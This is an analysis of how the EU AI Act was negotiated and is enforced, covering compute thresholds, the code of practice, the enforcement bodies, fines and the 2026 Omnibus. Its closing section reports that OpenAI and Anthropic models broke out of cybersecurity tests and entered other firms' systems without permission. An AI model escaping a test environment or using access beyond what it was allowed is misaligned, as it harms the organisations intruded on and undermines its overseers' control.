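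Those were Benifei's words. Tudorache's side of the argument appears in statements from before and after the paper, namely his October prediction that the rules would survive, his 2024 interview, and his 2026 case against relying on voluntary promises. In the interview he accepted part of the governments' reasoning, calling it "a very good argument" that the technology was young and changing fast. He thought this justified flexibility in how companies comply, but that the duties themselves belonged in the law.

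Parliament's negotiators took much the same position on 27 November. They were open to a code of practice if the law also set basic duties for all providers and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. A compromise text described by the Council of the EU (2023) then combined "very limited obligations" with codes of practice and used numerical thresholds to identify the models with systemic risk. In December, the negotiators settled on a version of that compromise.

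### Two tiers and a number

The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". All providers of these models have to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

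| Duty | June 2023 mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk only |
| Check training data for bias | All foundation models | Providers document their checks |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some open models |
| Energy | Measure and reduce use | Document use |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Generative models | No separate duty |
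| Summary of training data | Copyrighted material, generative models | All training content, all models |

Smaller developers therefore have much lighter duties than Parliament voted for. Tudorache got his technical criterion, and the laboratory in the recruitment example still has to inform the software firm.

The criterion is the amount of computation used to train a model. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications a computer performs. A common estimate is:

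operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to improve the model during training takes about four more.

Two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family fall on opposite sides of the line. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The smaller of the two has 70 billion parameters:

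6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The larger has 405 billion parameters:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three and a half times the threshold, so the law presumes systemic risk. The smaller model would also have exceeded the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

### Is computation a good measure of risk?

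A count of training operations does not show what a model can do, let alone what people will do with it. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation, so a new model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and the count does not include that computation. In 2024 Tudorache told Lin's interviewer that the measure "might be totally irrelevant in one year's time".

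He answered that the criteria were deliberately flexible and that the new AI Office would have to keep them up to date. The Commission can change the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it. A model below the threshold can also be classed as posing systemic risk, as several of the Act's negotiators stressed in Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). The Commission can designate such a model because of its size, impact or reach, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

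The number is also a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Capable models below the threshold are harder cases, and the law depends on the Commission noticing them.

The objection about European companies became somewhat weaker after the deal. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, had warned in October 2023 that the Act could "kill" the company. Mensch later told Le Monde that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us", according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The group also argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had used their access to the French and German governments to weaken the rules. The fears may therefore have been exaggerated, or the lobbying may have worked, and Mensch's remark is weak evidence of how Mistral would have coped with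 the June 2023 text.

Open models received special treatment, which matters to Mistral because it publishes some. In December 2023 the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) exempted most models whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public under a free licence, but kept certain duties. The final law also frees such models from much of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk, though their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

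Binding duties for model developers can also help smaller European firms. Many build products on other companies' models, and without a right to information from the developer, they would be responsible for flaws they could not examine.

### The code of practice

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had received the final code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

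Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) explained that providers may use the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show in another way that it does. France, Germany and Italy had instead wanted a code that would replace those duties. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused to.

The drafting reopened the argument about what the negotiators had agreed. In March 2025 Benifei and colleagues complained in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, that a draft made it voluntary for developers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. "This was never the intention of the trilogue agreement," they wrote. They argued that the threshold determines which models the stricter duties cover, and that a provider then has to consider every kind of systemic risk the Act names. Carme Artigas, who had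 led the Council's side, and Svenja Hahn, from Tudorache's group, also signed the letter.

Tudorache did not sign the letter, but this is weak evidence of what he thought, because by then he was working for the Commission, to which it was addressed. The politics had also changed. Parliament's research service said the code faced a difficult political situation because the EU was now trying to simplify its rules and catch up with its competitors (EPRS, 2025).

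Benifei cautiously welcomed the final code in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He said the drafters of the Act had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had won enough concessions that they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

In 2024, before the experts wrote the code, Tudorache said he expected the AI Office and the developers to work out together how to manage risks, report incidents and provide transparency. The Commission would then put the result into secondary legislation, which would apply until technical standards were ready. The first step largely happened, with many more participants than he had described, but the code published in July 2025 was still voluntary.

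## Who did Tudorache want to enforce the Act, and what did the law provide?

The Commission's 2021 bill left almost all enforcement to the member states. Each state would name its own authorities, which would check AI systems, demand documents from providers and, if necessary, order a system off the market. A European AI Board of national representatives would advise the Commission but could not overrule anyone.

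The bill had a procedure for disagreements between member states. Suppose the German authority ordered a recruitment tool off the German market and notified the other states. They would have three months to object. If one did, the Commission would decide within nine months of the notification whether the order was justified. If it sided with Germany, every other state would have to remove the tool as well.

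### The case against 27 regulators

Tudorache told CSIS in September 2022 that this model should not go ahead. His first objection was that 27 regulators would interpret the same rules differently. A company could follow a German regulator's advice and then learn from a French one that it had broken the law. That would defeat the purpose of a single European market, where a company should be able to sell everywhere under one set of rules.

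He said this had already happened with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities also enforce. He said each authority brought its own administrative culture and its own idea of its role, so companies had very different experiences from one state to the next. To address this problem, the GDPR has one national authority lead on a company's cross-border cases and lets a board of all the authorities settle disputes with a binding decision. Tudorache's complaint therefore holds only if these procedures have failed in practice. He asserted that they had, but gave no specific case or other evidence.

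His other objection was about expertise. Public bodies struggle to hire and keep people who understand AI well enough to talk to developers as equals. He thought that most of the 27 governments would fail if each had to compete for these people, but that one European body could compete with private employers.

This is a good argument for large general-purpose models, because few people know how to test them and the same model is sold in every member state. It is weaker for a bank's credit-scoring system, because a national banking supervisor already knows the bank and the local lending rules, and may need only a few AI specialists.

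### A European AI centre

Tudorache's own amendments proposed a new body, which he called the European AI Center, though he said the name mattered less than its powers. The center would ensure the law was applied and enforced the same way everywhere, and all member states would sit on its board. He did not explain at CSIS how it would divide work with national authorities.

Unusually, Tudorache also wanted companies that develop AI and people who represent its users to take part in the centre's decisions, including those about changing the high-risk list. The Commission had put that list in an annex so that it could be updated easily, and he argued that only people who work with the technology could keep it in line with reality. He wanted similar governance for the EU's other digital laws, because a separate board for each would help neither companies nor authorities.

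National governments had reasons to resist enforcement by an EU body. The Act covers AI that police, courts and border guards use, and few governments would welcome an EU body inspecting their police. EU countries have also traditionally checked product safety themselves, so many already had inspectors who knew the local companies and spoke their language. The Council's general approach of December 2022 kept enforcement mainly national.

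Cost was another problem. A new EU body would need offices and staff, and national authorities would still have to visit the hospitals and factories that use AI systems.

Giving companies a seat also risks letting them influence their own regulator. Tudorache himself told CSIS that many interests wanted to "carve themselves out" of the high-risk list to escape regulation. Under his plan, some of those interests would have helped decide what stayed on the list. Users' representatives would have had seats too, but they rarely have as many lawyers and engineers as a large company. A regulator can also learn what companies know by consulting them, without giving them a part in the decision.

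### What he and Benifei could agree on

In their joint draft of April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache proposed giving the AI Board more to do rather than creating a new centre. The Board would issue guidance, advise on changes to the high-risk list, and consult companies, campaigners and academics twice a year.

The Board would also help settle disputes between states. The authority in the country where the provider or user was established would take the lead, and if the authorities seriously disagreed, the Board would issue a recommendation within three months. The GDPR has a similar lead authority, but its board can issue a binding decision, so on this point the joint draft offered less protection against conflicting interpretations than the law Tudorache was criticising.

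It went much further on the Commission's powers. The Commission could take over a case if:

- an infringement was widespread, which the explanatory statement defined as affecting three or more states;
- a system posed a risk that was likely to affect at least 45 million people in the EU;
- national authorities had failed to act on a suspected infringement in several states.

The draft was inconsistent about the last of these. The explanatory statement set the threshold at three states, but the article set it at two.

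Once the Commission opened a case, the national authority had to stop its own investigation. The Commission could then inspect premises without warning, reverse engineer a system, demand its source code, fine the company and ban the system. The co-rapporteurs based this approach on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and said it would address enforcement problems seen "in other governance setups". So Benifei was also willing to centralise enforcement, at least when national authorities were not enough.

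The draft added a chapter on remedies, which the Commission's bill lacked. A bank customer who thought a credit scorer had violated her rights could complain to the national authority. The authority had to send her a preliminary response within three months and decide within six. If it missed those deadlines, or she disagreed with a decision that concerned her, she could go to court.

Parliament's mandate kept the right to complain and the right to go to court, and added a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The final law lets anyone complain to an authority and keeps a right to an explanation, but it sets no deadline for the authority's answer and drops the specific right to take the authority to court. The bank customer would have to rely on national law for that.

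### An independent office with few powers

In June 2023 Parliament voted for a Brussels-based AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. National authorities would sit on its management board alongside the Commission and several EU bodies. Companies and civil society would have an advisory forum instead of the direct role that Tudorache had wanted for them.

The Office would have little power to enforce the Act, though it resembled Tudorache's European AI centre. It would issue guidance, monitor foundation models, mediate between authorities and coordinate joint investigations. National authorities would keep the powers to investigate and fine, even for foundation models. Parliament also dropped the co-rapporteurs' proposal from a year earlier to let the Commission take over cases. The mandate therefore moved less enforcement to the EU level than their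 joint draft would have.

### Who enforces the final law

The negotiators took the name of Parliament's AI Office but made it part of the Commission. They divided the work as follows:

| Body | Who sits on it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
| National authorities | Chosen by each state | Enforce the rules for most AI systems |
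| AI Board | One representative per state | Coordinates and advises |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Advises and warns the AI Office about risky models |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society, academics | Advises the Board and the Commission |

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. This arrangement is closer to what Tudorache argued for in 2022 than Parliament's mandate was.

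Enforcement by the Commission is less independent because the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and conducts trade policy with the United States, where many of the largest developers are based. Either role could make it more reluctant to act against a company. An independent body would have been better protected from such pressure, though it would have taken time to set up.

For other systems, the final law is much closer to the Commission's 2021 plan. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the tool. If states disagree about the tool, the Commission has six months to settle the dispute. The 2021 plan allowed nine months, which the co-rapporteurs had wanted to cut to three.

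### How high are the fines?

The joint draft left the Commission's maximum fines unchanged. Parliament's mandate raised the maximum only for prohibited practices and lowered most of the others. For a large company, each maximum below is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Proposal, 2021 | Mandate, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
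| Data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | None | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice rose from €600 million in the proposal to €700 million in the final law. The maximum fine for training a high-risk system on poor data fell from €600 million to €300 million.

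Small firms did better still, because the final law caps their fines at the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000 for a prohibited practice, compared with €30 million under the Commission's proposal.

### The Omnibus moves more cases to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, also changed who enforces the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The AI Office's new powers took effect on 2 August, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

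The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The amended text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes the Office the only supervisor of such systems, including when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also makes the Office the only supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

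National authorities still do much of the supervision. The exceptions to central supervision include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so the bank's own credit scorer remains with a national supervisor. These are mostly areas where governments had the strongest reasons to resist a central regulator.

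Under the new division, the AI Office supervises a recruitment tool that a laboratory sells and has built on its own model, but national authorities supervise a rival tool that a software firm sells and has built on the same model. Both tools have to meet the same requirements, but different regulators will interpret those requirements, which is the problem Tudorache described in 2022.

The Omnibus also gave the Office many of the powers the co-rapporteurs had wanted for the Commission. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they need a judge's approval where national law requires it. The Office can fine companies and add a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

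A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can still ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Office must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

### The first test

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Euronews wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

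Tudorache's point about expertise has held up fairly well. The Omnibus cites states' delays in setting up their authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also cites late technical standards, which a European AI centre would not necessarily have produced any faster.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Its unit for evaluating models reportedly has 36 people, while the largest developers employ thousands, but the 27 member states could hardly have each assembled a team that size. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems.

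After he left Parliament, Tudorache returned to the subject in the CSIS podcast episode *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, which spends about 17 minutes on the future of the AI Office.

His argument about conflicting interpretations is harder to test. Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so national authorities have had little chance to disagree about them.

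The AI Office's first major case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The victims included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The Office asked both developers for more information in October. By early December it was assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

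A single regulator has an advantage here because the two companies have to answer one set of questions instead of 27, and the same officials can compare their answers. But the Commission has not been especially quick, since formal investigations would begin at least four months after it got its powers.

It has also left doubt about what the law means. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and the companies could argue that this exclusion covers failed tests. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is debatable whether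 a test that was meant to stay in a simulation counts as real-world testing.

Much may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market when it escaped. If the Commission decides that the Act applies and fines either company, the company can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union.
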